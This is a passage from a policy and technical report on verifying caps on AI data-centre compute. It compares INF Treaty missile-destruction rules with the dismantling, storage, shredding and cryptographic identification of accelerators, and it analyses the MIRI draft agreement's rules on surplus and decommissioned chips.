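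The ban on instruments presumably kept the owner from using the burning as a test. Inspectors observed continuously because an owner could otherwise have swapped a real stage for a dummy between the count and the fire, and nobody could have told the difference afterwards. Inspectors of scrapped tanks could leave and come back, because they could match serial numbers on the pieces. Shredded accelerators would be more like burnt rocket motors, so inspectors would have to watch them from the count until they were shredded.

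Between July 1988 and May 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed an average of two or three missiles a day. The reference campus would have to remove 4,045 racks, only about 1.5 times the number of missiles destroyed, so a separate signed record for each rack seems feasible. Inspectors would probably need a machine to read the serial numbers of the campus's 291,240 excess chips.

Shorter-range missiles had to leave service well before their destruction. Each side had 90 days to move the deployed ones, and all their launchers, to the elimination sites. According to Richter, the missiles and launchers then had to be kept at least 1,000 kilometres apart. In July 1988, the Soviet Union emptied an SS-12 base near the Pacific. One train took 14 launchers 7,200 kilometres to Belorussia, and another took 20 missiles 4,200 kilometres to Kazakhstan. Even if the Soviet Union had abandoned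 the treaty that summer, it would have needed time to reunite the missiles with their launchers. Racks awaiting destruction could be split up in the same way, with the accelerators in one country and the servers or power equipment in another.

### Why the cuts had to miss the joints

The protocol has a separate set of instructions for each type of missile. Those for the two best-known missiles differ mainly in how they treat the launch vehicle:

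| Item | SS-20 | Pershing II |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | Blow it up in its launch canister, or burn the stages | Blow up or burn the stages |
| Remaining fuel, nozzles and motor cases | Burn, crush, flatten or blow up | Burn, crush, flatten or blow up |
| Front section | Crush or flatten, along with the re-entry vehicles that shield the warheads | Crush or flatten |
| Mechanism that raises and fires the missile | Remove it and cut each component in half | Remove it and cut each component in half |
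| Chassis of the launch vehicle | Cut off at least 0.78 metres behind the rear axle | Cut in half |

The owner had to make the cuts through the launch mechanism, and the single cut across the Pershing II chassis, "at locations that are not assembly joints". An assembly joint is a place where the factory fastened two parts together, so a mechanic who separates them there can put them back together with the same bolts. After a cut through solid metal, the mechanic has to align and weld the pieces, and the result may not be strong enough to hold a missile. The White House claimed only that the rule made reassembly "substantially more difficult".

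Technicians would empty an AI campus mostly by separating equipment at its assembly joints. They would unplug cables, slide servers out of racks and perhaps lift circuit boards out of servers, and they could reverse every step. Iran's engineers took apart centrifuges and their pipes in much the same way. To meet the INF standard, the owner would have to cut or crush the accelerators themselves.

The United States had proposed cutting its own launch vehicles in half, but the SS-20's vehicle lost only its launch equipment, its supports and a piece of its tail. The Soviet Union may have wanted to use the rest of the truck for other work. The protocol also let the two sides agree on other methods that achieved the same result.

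### What the owner could take out first

Before a missile reached the elimination site, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance elements, arguably the missile's most valuable parts. Richter points out that the treaty had no rules for counting, checking or dismantling warheads. The 654 SS-20s alone could have carried 1,962 warheads.

The White House gave the Senate three reasons why the treaty did not require the destruction of warheads and guidance systems. Destroying them would be "meaningless" unless the treaty also banned the manufacture of new ones. Such a ban would be extremely difficult to verify because warheads are small. The United States also wanted to keep the fissile material for its own security needs.

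The exemption was less damaging than it sounds, because a warhead can't reach a distant target by itself and the treaty banned possessing or producing the missiles that would have carried it. The owner could still use the material in other weapons, including the long-range missiles and bombs that the treaty didn't cover. So the treaty removed a particular threat, chiefly to Europe and Asia, without necessarily reducing either country's stock of nuclear explosives.

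An AI agreement with a similar exemption would achieve much less, because the owner could remove the accelerators before inspectors crushed the racks and install them in new servers at another site. The owner would lose only equipment that many companies can build. The exemption worked for missiles because the destroyed part was large, easy to recognise and hard to replace, whereas the hard-to-replace part of an AI rack is the accelerator, which is small.

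The first of the three reasons is also an argument against destroying any accelerators while factories are allowed to make more. The American negotiators applied it consistently, requiring the destruction of missiles, whose production they were banning, but not of the parts whose production would continue.

### Launches, foundations and lost missiles

In the first six months each side could also eliminate up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them without warheads. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s from two bases in Siberia, with American inspectors present, and the United States launched none. Several rules kept these launches from serving as tests. The launching side had to ignite every stage, wait at least six hours between launches and collect only the data it needed for safety. It could not use the missiles as targets in missile defence practice.

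Each side could put 15 missiles, 15 launchers and 15 canisters on display after removing the fuel and disabling the launch mechanism. They also had to eliminate inert training missiles, though inspectors had a right to see only the results.

Each country destroyed its fixed structures, such as the shelters for SS-20 launchers, where they stood. It had to remove the building and then dig up or blow up the foundation. The remains had to stay visible to the other side's satellites for six months, or until inspectors had visited. This was easy to check, and it delayed any return to the site. The power and cooling equipment of a large AI campus is also partly outdoors, so an agreement that required its removal could use the same rule. Removing that equipment would also keep anyone from quickly refilling the empty halls with accelerators.

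If a missile was lost or destroyed in an accident, its owner had 48 hours to report the type, the approximate place and the circumstances. The missile then counted as eliminated, and the other side could inspect the site. A missile weighs many tonnes, so its loss would be hard to fake. But a warehouse fire or a stolen truck could account for thousands of accelerators at once, and inspectors might find too little debris to count. An agreement might have to keep counting lost chips toward the owner's total until someone finds them.

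### Four hundred inspections

The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency for this work in January 1988. Early estimates were that it would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, over ten times what the IAEA later spent on checking the Iran agreement. By the summer of 1991 it had carried out four kinds of visit:

| Inspection | What the inspectors checked | American inspections |
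|---|---|---|
| Baseline | whether each site held what its owner had declared | 114 |
| Elimination | the destruction of missiles and launchers | 129 |
| Closeout | whether a closed site was really empty | 133 |
| Short-notice | any declared base or support site, open or closed | 60 |

The Soviet Union declared 130 sites and the United States only 31, so Soviet teams had fewer sites to inspect. According to Harahan, they carried out more than 230 inspections in total.

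The baseline inspections took place in July and August 1988, before most of the destruction. For short-notice inspections, a team flew to an agreed airport and named its site only after landing. The host then had an hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors could still visit closed sites, which mattered because the Soviet Union converted some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Inspectors would need the same continued access to a data hall whose owner had replaced its accelerators with ordinary servers.

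The inspectors used tape measures, scales, a radiation detector and Polaroid cameras, which their hosts operated for them. They could search only places large enough to hold a banned missile, a stage of one, a launcher or other listed equipment. That limit protected other military secrets without weakening the inspection, because the banned items would not fit anywhere smaller. Dozens of accelerators, however, could fit in a filing cabinet, so inspectors of an AI site would need to search almost everywhere or rely on seals.

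They also had no right to visit undeclared sites, so each country depended on its satellites and spies to find secret bases.

### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

The treaty banned producing the missiles as well as possessing them. The production ban was harder to check because a Soviet factory at Votkinsk went on making the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and watched its gate day and night. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made motors for the Pershing II. The treaty allowed this monitoring for up to 13 years.

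The Americans also installed an X-ray machine for railway wagons at Votkinsk. In March 1990 the Soviet managers disputed the operating rules and sent out three missiles that had not been X-rayed, although inspectors had examined the wagons by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both countries met at the factory, and the machine was in use by the end of the month.

At the converted bases, inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the closed canisters, because the single warhead of an SS-25 gives off a different pattern from the three of an SS-20. If a reading differed by more than 50% from the standard they had recorded in 1989, the Soviets had to open the canister. The Soviet Union also had to open the roofs of its SS-25 garages for American satellites up to six times a year.

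Chip factories would be harder to monitor this way. At Votkinsk, inspectors had to distinguish a legal missile from a banned one. Under a facility cap, the same chip would be legal at a site below the cap and illegal at one that had already reached it, so inspectors could not tell whether a chip was legal by measuring it at the factory gate. They could still count the chips and record each shipment's destination, which would give inspectors at other sites a list to check against.

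Monitoring continued after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Six of the new states had sites open to inspection, and four of them, including Russia and Ukraine, participated actively. The inspection rights expired at the end of May 2001, although the ban itself had no end date.

### The new Russian missile

The American intelligence director Dan Coats said in 2018 that Russia probably began to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* relays his account of how Russia disguised the tests. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked like a violation alone, but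 together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile of forbidden range. Russia had completed the tests by 2015 and had apparently deployed the missile by the end of 2016.

The United States raised its concerns in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it throughout. It later said that the missile, the 9M729, had flown less than 480 kilometres in its longest test, and it accused the United States of violating the treaty with drones, test rockets and a land-based launcher. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania couldn't fire banned missiles. The United States wanted the missile destroyed, and its officials argued that inspectors couldn't determine its range from a display. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

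Longer inspections might not have prevented this. Inspectors at the Votkinsk gate were checking for ballistic missiles, and the Americans had no general right to inspect cruise missile factories. The treaty also let both countries build cruise missiles for ships and aircraft, so Russia's engineers kept the skills. Russia Matters cites a 2017 *New York Times* report that Russia had converted its ship-launched Kalibr missile for use on land. Russia described the 9M729 as an upgrade of the Iskander, which was also legal, so by either account Russia started from an existing weapon.

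The United States also kept the option of building a ground-launched missile. It began research on one in 2017, which the treaty allowed because the ban covered production and flight tests but not research.

Destroying the old missiles still had a lasting effect, because no SS-20 or Pershing II could return to service when the treaty failed. About 25 years passed between the destruction of the last SS-20 and the first reported deployment of the 9M729. Russia spent roughly a decade of that time developing the new missile, though it was working in secret and might have gone faster in the open. A company that had destroyed its excess accelerators could replace them without secret design work or disguised tests, by ordering more of the same model from a factory that was legally making them for other customers. The delay would depend on how many the factory could spare.

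## Dismantling, warehousing and scrapping accelerators in practice

Owners of large computers already do most of the physical work that a facility cap would require. They unplug thousands of accelerators, store some in warehouses and shred others, though for commercial reasons and without foreign inspectors. The best-documented case is Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee shut down in August 2019.

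### Titan and Summit

Titan contained 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Farewell Titan* (2019). Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) describes how Cray, Titan's manufacturer, removed it. A contractor spent three days draining more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of refrigerant. Workers then disconnected the power, shut off the chilled water and cut the data cables under the floor. Over 23 days, eight Cray employees moved the 200 cabinets and related equipment, 195 tonnes in all, to the loading dock. Fifteen trucks carried everything nearly 1,000 miles to a recycling plant in Dallas. Paul Abston, who managed the data centre, said the work was "just nuts and bolts and cables and plugs" and less intense than people might imagine.

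If those eight people did all the work, each cabinet took about one person-day. Mission Critical Magazine's *Taking a Value-Based Approach to Decommissioning* gives higher figures, more than 40 people and 350 tons of equipment, perhaps because it includes the preparation and parts of the building's own plant. Forty people working for all 23 days would mean nearly five person-days per cabinet. At these rates, 100 workers would need roughly five weeks to six months to clear the reference campus's 4,045 excess racks.

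In Dallas, the recycling company Regency Technologies took the cabinets apart by hand and shredded the circuit boards, processors and GPUs to recover gold and platinum. Cray kept some GPUs as spares for another customer's machine. It sold only the memory for reuse, because the GPUs had unusual packaging and separating them from their assemblies would have cost more than they were worth.

Titan was still the twelfth most powerful computer in the world when Oak Ridge shut it down. Oak Ridge could have given groups of cabinets to universities, but a staff member quoted in HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019) said the power and cooling would have cost the universities too much. Oak Ridge had thousands of working accelerators shredded, though no treaty required it, because they were seven years old and nobody wanted them.

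Much less is public about the GPUs in Summit, which Oak Ridge ran from 2018 to November 2024. Summit had 27,648 GPUs in 4,608 servers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ORNL shreds 32,000 disk drives from Summit supercomputer*, and Oak Ridge Today reported that its cabinets, file system and overhead equipment weighed more than 340 tons. Oak Ridge has apparently published no account of what became of the GPUs. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes how Oak Ridge scrapped Summit's first storage system in the summer of 2024.

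Workers removed 32,494 hard drives one at a time, locked them in bins and fed them into a mobile shredder. With about 10,000 more drives from other systems, the job took just under two months. The shredder could in theory process 3,500 drives a day, so shredding alone should have taken about 12 days. Removing and handling the drives probably took most of the remaining time. Experience and outside help also made a difference, as the laboratory's own staff took nine months to handle about 20,000 drives in 2019.

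### Taking out a liquid-cooled rack

A GB300 rack is harder to remove than a cabinet of disks because coolant runs through it. Lenovo, which sells a version of the rack, publishes the procedures. The technician first pulls out the thick power connectors, which can take two people. The technician then closes the valves, detaches the hoses from the building's coolant supply, and uses compressed air to clear the manifolds, the vertical pipes that feed coolant to each level of the rack. Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack* allows about ten minutes for each manifold.

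An owner who wanted to keep the racks could remove only the 18 compute trays, which hold four accelerators each. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* has these main steps:

1. Switch off the tray and disconnect its cables.
2. Slide it out of the rack and onto a mechanical lift.
3. Blow compressed air through its coolant pipes for about five minutes.
4. Fill the pipes with nitrogen under pressure.
5. Attach a tag with the date, the technician's name, the pressure and the type of coolant.
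6. Put the tray in a bag, apply a tamper label, and pack it in a carton. A pallet holds at most four.

The reference campus would have to remove 72,810 trays, enough to fill about 18,200 pallets. If each tray took one technician an hour, 100 technicians working eight-hour days would finish in three months. Lenovo uses the tag and the tamper label for ordinary returns, but an inspector could add a seal and record the serial numbers at the same point, before the tray left the hall.

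Moving complete racks requires less handling but adds weight. The trays, switches and empty frame weigh about 880 kilograms in total, based on Lenovo's product guide, excluding the power supplies, coolant pipes and main cabling. Nvidia has given a weight of about 1.36 tonnes for its similar GB200 rack. At that weight, the 4,045 racks would total 5,500 tonnes and fill around 420 trucks if each carried the same load as Titan's trucks.

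Standing side by side, they would cover about 2,900 square metres, less than half a football pitch, though aisles for inspectors would add to that. The store would need little heating or cooling. Lenovo specifies that a rack filled with nitrogen can withstand temperatures from −40 to 70°C, while one with water still in it has to stay at 5°C or above.

It is less certain how well such racks would survive ten years in a warehouse, since none is that old. The coolant connectors may be a weak point. In 2024 the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a water-cooled supercomputer without GPUs, for about $480,000. According to the listing, faulty connectors were spraying water.

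### Accelerators already in storage

Some companies have new accelerators in storage because they have nowhere to run them. In November 2025 Nadella told the BG2 podcast that Microsoft's problem was a shortage of finished buildings with power, and that it had "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He didn't say how many.

An agreement that counted only installed chips would miss this stock of uninstalled ones. It might also let a company meet part of its obligation with hardware it wasn't using, as Iran did with its idle centrifuges. A company that had chips but no power for them would quickly refill any halls that a cap emptied.

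Nvidia's H20 chips ended up in storage for political reasons. Nvidia had slowed the chip down so it could legally sell it in China, but in April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for those sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it couldn't sell and supplies it had promised to buy. It had expected a $5.5 billion charge, but found it could reuse some of the materials.

The US government agreed to grant licences that summer, and Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China. But the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them, and Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the following quarter. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much faster H200, which left even less reason to buy an H20. The H20s still worked as well as ever, but government decisions had changed the demand for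 them. A government that stored accelerators under an agreement would face the same kind of risk, because a later decision about exports or production could make its stock nearly worthless or suddenly valuable.

### How stored chips lose value

Depreciation schedules give a first estimate of how fast servers lose value. At the start of 2025 Meta began spreading the cost of most of its servers over five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Assuming a GB300 rack cost $4 million, the reference campus's excess racks would have cost $16 billion and would lose about $2.9 billion in value a year on Meta's schedule, whether or not they were running.

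Second-hand prices are harder to find because few large AI machines have come up for sale. On 28 October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* reported that a seller was offering 300 retired racks for $59.7 million. They contained 9,600 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, and 4,200 ordinary processors. That is about $6,200 per accelerator, with everything else included. Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server cost $199,000 at launch, or about $25,000 per accelerator, so the seller was asking about a quarter of the launch price for hardware up to six years old.

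The racks may sell for far less than the asking price, which is nearly $20,000 per H100-equivalent, measured by 8-bit operations. That looks high for hardware that uses so much more power for the same work. Even a fraction of it would exceed what Titan's GPUs were worth at about the same age. Likely reasons include demand for AI chips and the design of the hardware. *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026) reports the view of Linda Li, of the recycling company Re-Teck, that before installing AI hardware, owners should plan what will happen to it after its first use.

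Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. Abston estimated that one new cabinet could replace five of Titan's. A stored B300 that still works in 2036 will be as fast as it is now, but it may be too inefficient to be worth running.

That process depends on factories continuing to make better chips. If an agreement also restricted new production, the stored chips would have less competition and keep much more of their value. Their owners would then have a stronger reason to take them back, and inspectors couldn't rely on aging to make the chips harmless.

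### What destruction has to reach

Crushing a rack could leave its most valuable parts intact. From the inside out, a GB300 rack consists of the following:

| Part | What it does | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies, two per B300 | Perform the arithmetic | Very little outside their package, but only an advanced chip factory can replace them |
| Stacked memory, eight stacks per B300 | Supplies the dies with data | Possibly reuse it with other chips, if it came off undamaged |
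| Package | Joins the dies and memory and connects them to the board | Solder it to a new board and run it |
| Board, with two B300s and one Grace processor | Provides power and connections | Run it in another tray, or salvage the Grace processor and its memory |
| Tray and rack | Hold, cool and link the boards | Fit new boards |

A die is a piece of silicon with circuits etched into it. Each of the B300's two logic dies is about three centimetres long. Beside them is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of thin memory dies. Nvidia's suppliers bond all of this into a single package, which is what most people mean by a chip.

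The package is therefore the smallest part that still works as an accelerator. Repair shops in China already remove the processors from Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards and solder them to new boards with twice the memory. These shops can separate a product at its solder joints, which makes those joints similar to the assembly joints that the INF Treaty required cuts to avoid.

Memory stacks are harder to recover because the supplier fixes them firmly next to the logic dies, but people want them. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers had attached memory stacks weakly to cheap chips so that Chinese buyers could get around export controls by removing the stacks.

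A rule for destroying accelerators would therefore have to require the owner to break both logic dies, and preferably the memory stacks as well. Silicon is brittle, and a crack across a die cuts so many wires that the die will almost certainly never work again. The owner could keep the power supplies, pumps and frames, and probably the Grace processors too if the agreement didn't cover them. But Lenovo warns that these processors are soldered to the board, so someone would have to cut or desolder each one before shredding the board.

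### What a certificate of destruction proves

Companies that retire computers worry mostly about data. Route Fifty (2015) quotes a specialist who found new users for retired supercomputers. He could take their processors, memory and motherboards, but never their hard drives or flash memory, because of the security risk. An inspector enforcing a cap would care more about the processors than the stored data.

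The standard American guidance also focuses on data. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in its second revision in September 2025, distinguishes three levels of treatment. To "clear" a device, the owner overwrites or resets it so that ordinary software can't recover the data. To "purge" it, the owner makes recovery infeasible even in a laboratory. To "destroy" it, the owner also makes the device unable to store data again.

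These definitions hardly constrain what happens to an accelerator. Its stacked memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so an unplugged B300 has almost no data to protect apart from the basic software stored on small chips. An owner could follow NIST's guidance and still sell the accelerator fully working the next day.

Even shredding might not be enough. The machine at Oak Ridge tore hard drives into strips a few inches long, and a whole B300 logic die would fit on one. The shredder's teeth would probably crack the die, but someone would have to examine the pieces to be sure. For solid-state drives with classified data, the US National Security Agency requires particles of no more than 2 millimetres. Shredding accelerators to the same limit would leave no usable part, and an inspector could check the particle size with a sieve.

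Recyclers normally give the customer a certificate that lists serial numbers, the method and the date. The owner can use it to show an auditor that the drives are gone. But the recycler works for the owner, and typically copies the serial numbers from labels or from the owner's list. Regency told Oak Ridge's writer that its tools and processes were confidential, which a foreign inspector could hardly accept. A certificate that rival governments would trust, such as the one in the MIRI draft, needs an outside witness and a reliable way to establish what was shredded.

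### Telling one chip from another

Every large operator has failed accelerators and loses nothing by destroying them. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to at least 2% of those in use. On the reference campus, that means 1,656 trays with 6,624 accelerators, which are stored outside the racks and are easy to overlook in a count. Before the inspectors arrived, the owner could put failed trays into the racks and hold back working ones.

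It could also substitute less powerful chips. The H20 uses the same basic design as the H100 with much of it switched off, and performs about 15% as many 8-bit operations. An inspector who saw only the outside of the package would find it difficult to tell the two apart, and would have no hope of doing so after shredding.

Serial numbers are the simplest defence. Nvidia prints them on the hardware and also stores identifiers that software can read. Labels can be moved, though, and a dishonest owner could alter the software that displays the stored numbers. A cryptographic key is much harder to fake. Since the H100, Nvidia has given each of its data-centre GPUs a private key in the factory, a secret number that should never leave the chip, and has issued a certificate for the matching public key. An inspector can use it like this:

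1. The inspector sends the accelerator a random number, so that it can't reuse an old answer.
2. The accelerator signs the number with its private key.
3. The inspector checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate, which identifies one particular chip.
4. The accelerator performs a demanding calculation, and the inspector checks the answer and the time it took.

The last step is necessary because a damaged or deliberately slowed chip might still sign. The inspector also has to isolate the equipment from outside networks, or a good accelerator in another building could supply the answers.

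Testing and sealing accelerators is easiest before anyone dismantles the rack. Once technicians have drained the rack, a test needs a new supply of coolant and up to 140 kilowatts of power. While the rack is still in the data hall, the inspector could test all 72 accelerators together, seal the trays, follow them to the shredder and check the seals there.

Inspectors could also retest randomly chosen trays from the shredder queue. If 1% of the 291,240 accelerators were duds and inspectors chose 299 individually at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95. They would need to test more accelerators if they chose whole trays, because an owner would probably put several duds in the same tray.

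Nvidia issues the certificates for its keys, so a Chinese inspector might suspect that the company could produce a second valid key for the US government. An American inspector would have the same doubt about Huawei's chips. The timed calculation doesn't depend on the manufacturer's honesty in the same way, so rivals might put more trust in it, and in seals and their own records of each serial number.

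## The MIRI draft agreement on surplus and decommissioned chips

Recyclers work for the owner of the chips, so rival governments would need their own rules for accelerators that leave service. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted such rules in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

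The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies only to unmonitored clusters. Monitored sites have no size cap, so the reference campus could keep all 331,200 of its accelerators if inspectors could watch how it used them. The draft also requires inspectors to account for surplus and broken chips, and a facility cap would need similar rules.

MIRI has kept these terms. Its *Summary* describes the same limits, and the conference version, published in July 2026, refers readers to the original for the text of the agreement.

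### Why a site cap would add little

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors to approve runs above 10²². Large sites can do that much computing very quickly. An appendix gives the times for clusters of different sizes, on the assumption that each chip does 8-bit arithmetic at half its full speed. The first row below applies the same assumption to the reference campus:

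| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 828,000 (reference campus) | 20 minutes | day 1 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

Cutting the reference campus to the illustrative cap of 100,000 would give inspectors less than three hours to notice a violation. Giving them months would require a cap of about 100, which would spread the campus's chips across 8,280 sites. The training limit is so low that inspectors have to monitor the chips themselves, whatever the size of the site.

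Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because few individuals own that many. They expect small clusters to be hard to find, but would still let inspectors lower the limit, perhaps to 8.

### Finding, listing and moving chips

Article V gives each country 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, list it and gather the chips into declared facilities. Existing data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are, under the same owner, if inspectors can secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 have to move into larger facilities, where their owners could keep using them remotely.

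The draft would prohibit countries from spreading their chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible. The Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the inspections, could order them to use fewer locations. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

Each country submits a register of its clusters by the same 120-day deadline, then updates it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them.

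Six B300s come to 15 H100-equivalents, just under the limit, and two of the reference campus's four-chip trays in one building would exceed it. The draft forbids owners to divide a cluster to get below the limit, or to rotate chips among small sites to avoid monitoring. It also treats chips at different addresses as one cluster if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. The same-job condition is important because the slowest DiLoCo schedule can train a trillion-parameter model with only about 6 gigabits per second, which is below the bandwidth threshold.

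The timetable is not entirely consistent. Article V allows 120 days for all clusters above 16, but in the appendix the authors expect the search for those between 16 and 100 to take two years. They also acknowledge that countries might have to build more data centre space before they could gather the chips. Few existing halls can cool modern racks, so 120 days looks too short for much of the moving, though the largest campuses could avoid moving their chips.

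On the first day of the agreement, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the major data centres to stop anyone smuggling chips out. They would be too late to stop chips that had already been moved, as the Soviet Union moved tanks before the CFE Treaty. The MIRI paper therefore recommends that governments trace chips through sales records and intelligence before the agreement takes effect. It estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

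After that, a country must give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the Technical Body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move and can demand chain-of-custody records. In an emergency, the owner can move the chips first and have the transfer verified afterwards.

The approval requirement is new. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only let inspectors observe. The later draft also lets each member of its Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, veto the Technical Body's decisions. China could therefore block an American company from moving racks between two American sites, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese company.

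### When a chip stops counting

Under paragraph 7 of Article V, chips that are "broken, defective, surplus, or otherwise decommissioned" count as working chips until the Technical Body has coordinated the certification of their destruction. Without this rule, an owner could declare working accelerators broken, take them off the register and install them elsewhere.

The draft also covers uninstalled chips, because it defines a cluster as any set of chips above the limit, powered or not. A warehouse of new accelerators waiting for a data centre would need to be a declared facility, and so would the reference campus's store of spare trays.

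In the MIRI draft, counting a surplus chip means only that someone has to monitor it. If a facility cap used the same wording, a single warehouse holding all of the campus's excess accelerators would count as having about seven times the capacity the illustrative cap allows. The owner would need eight warehouses, unless the agreement exempted sealed chips.

Countries also may not destroy chips without oversight, because an owner could otherwise hide chips and claim to have destroyed them. The owner must use an approved method, and the Technical Body must receive a destruction certificate. The draft has no separate rule for chips lost in a fire, but they would presumably count as broken and stay on the register until someone certified the remains.

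Nobody may salvage or resell components from these chips without the Technical Body's permission. This rule is stricter than the CFE Treaty, which let owners keep a tank's engine, and the INF Treaty, which let them remove a missile's warhead and guidance system. It would stop an owner from removing memory stacks for use in other accelerators. Governments could also buy broken chips cheaply and have them destroyed, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

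The draft leaves the technical details to an unwritten annex, so it approves no method of destruction and sets no maximum fragment size. It also does not explain how an inspector would confirm that the chip entering the shredder is the one on the register. It is unclear whether the salvage rule covers only the chips or also the power supplies and pumps around them, which the draft elsewhere counts as AI hardware. The answer could determine whether the owner of a campus with 4,045 surplus racks recovers any of their value.

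### Switching chips off where they stand

Article VII provides an alternative to removal. It requires continuous checks on how monitored chips are used, through measures such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the Technical Body finds that these checks can't rule out forbidden work, the owner must switch the hardware off. Inspectors, or another approved method, must then continually confirm that it stays off.

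Checking that chips are powered off is easiest when the whole site is shut down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, suggests measuring the site's power draw, accounting for any generators and perhaps using thermal images. If only some servers are off, inspectors may need cameras or visits. The report also warns that unplugging an entire data centre would interrupt any other important computing there, which is one reason to keep AI chips separate.

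A facility cap would require a partial shutdown. The reference campus would run 555 racks and leave 4,045 idle, and the site would draw about 121 megawatts. Turning on one idle rack would add about 140 kilowatts, or 0.1%, which a meter at the site's boundary could easily miss. The operator would need to put the idle racks in separate halls so that inspectors could cut and meter the power supply to each hall.

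The owner could power chips off almost at once, whereas clearing the racks would take weeks or months. The idle racks would also occupy the halls, so nobody could install new accelerators there. But the owner could switch the chips on again nearly as quickly, just as Iran restarted the centrifuges it had left in place much faster than those it had stored. Powering chips off therefore works better when there is a temporary doubt about what they are doing than when the aim is a lasting cut.

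Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the dependable last resort when monitoring and power-off leave doubts.

### The authors' case for keeping chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their own plan, which is that a country that still had its chips could abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If the coalition had instead decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to intervene.

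The MIRI draft replies that strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the rules, should be enough. Keeping the chips would let people go on using existing AI models, and the right to own chips under supervision would give countries a reason to join. The draft does not consider a longer breakout time "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips", and describes itself as an attempt to balance costs and benefits. The 2026 version repeats the exchange unchanged.

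The decade in the objection depends on closing the factories as well as destroying the chips. The draft would let production continue under monitoring, with an optional annual limit that allows for replacements and modest growth. Destroying surplus accelerators while factories kept making new ones would gain much less time. The draft gives no estimate of how much, although this case matters most for a facility cap.

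MIRI's argument about benefits is strongest for chips in use. A surplus accelerator in a warehouse isn't answering questions or running medical software, but it still shortens the time a country would need to break out. The reference campus would need only a small fraction of its surplus as spares. The argument gives little support for keeping the rest, but paragraph 7 would let an owner keep them indefinitely.

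Verification should work well at declared sites, where inspectors are always present, as long as they can tell permitted work from forbidden work. According to the MIRI draft, detecting the training of a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is doing. The draft also says that, as of August 2025, existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. Models have improved a great deal since then. If current ones can do much of the work of AI research, the draft's reasoning implies that inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which the draft predicts would be more invasive.

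Enforcement looks weaker. A country accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, then another 24 hours to grant access if the Council orders a challenge inspection. In those six days the reference campus could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 400 times the training limit. The draft sets that limit below the level its authors consider dangerous, so a brief violation might do no harm, and resident inspectors could report it much sooner. But the Council, whose only members are the United States and China, decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The earlier treaty draft needed only a majority of a 15-member council to approve an inspection.

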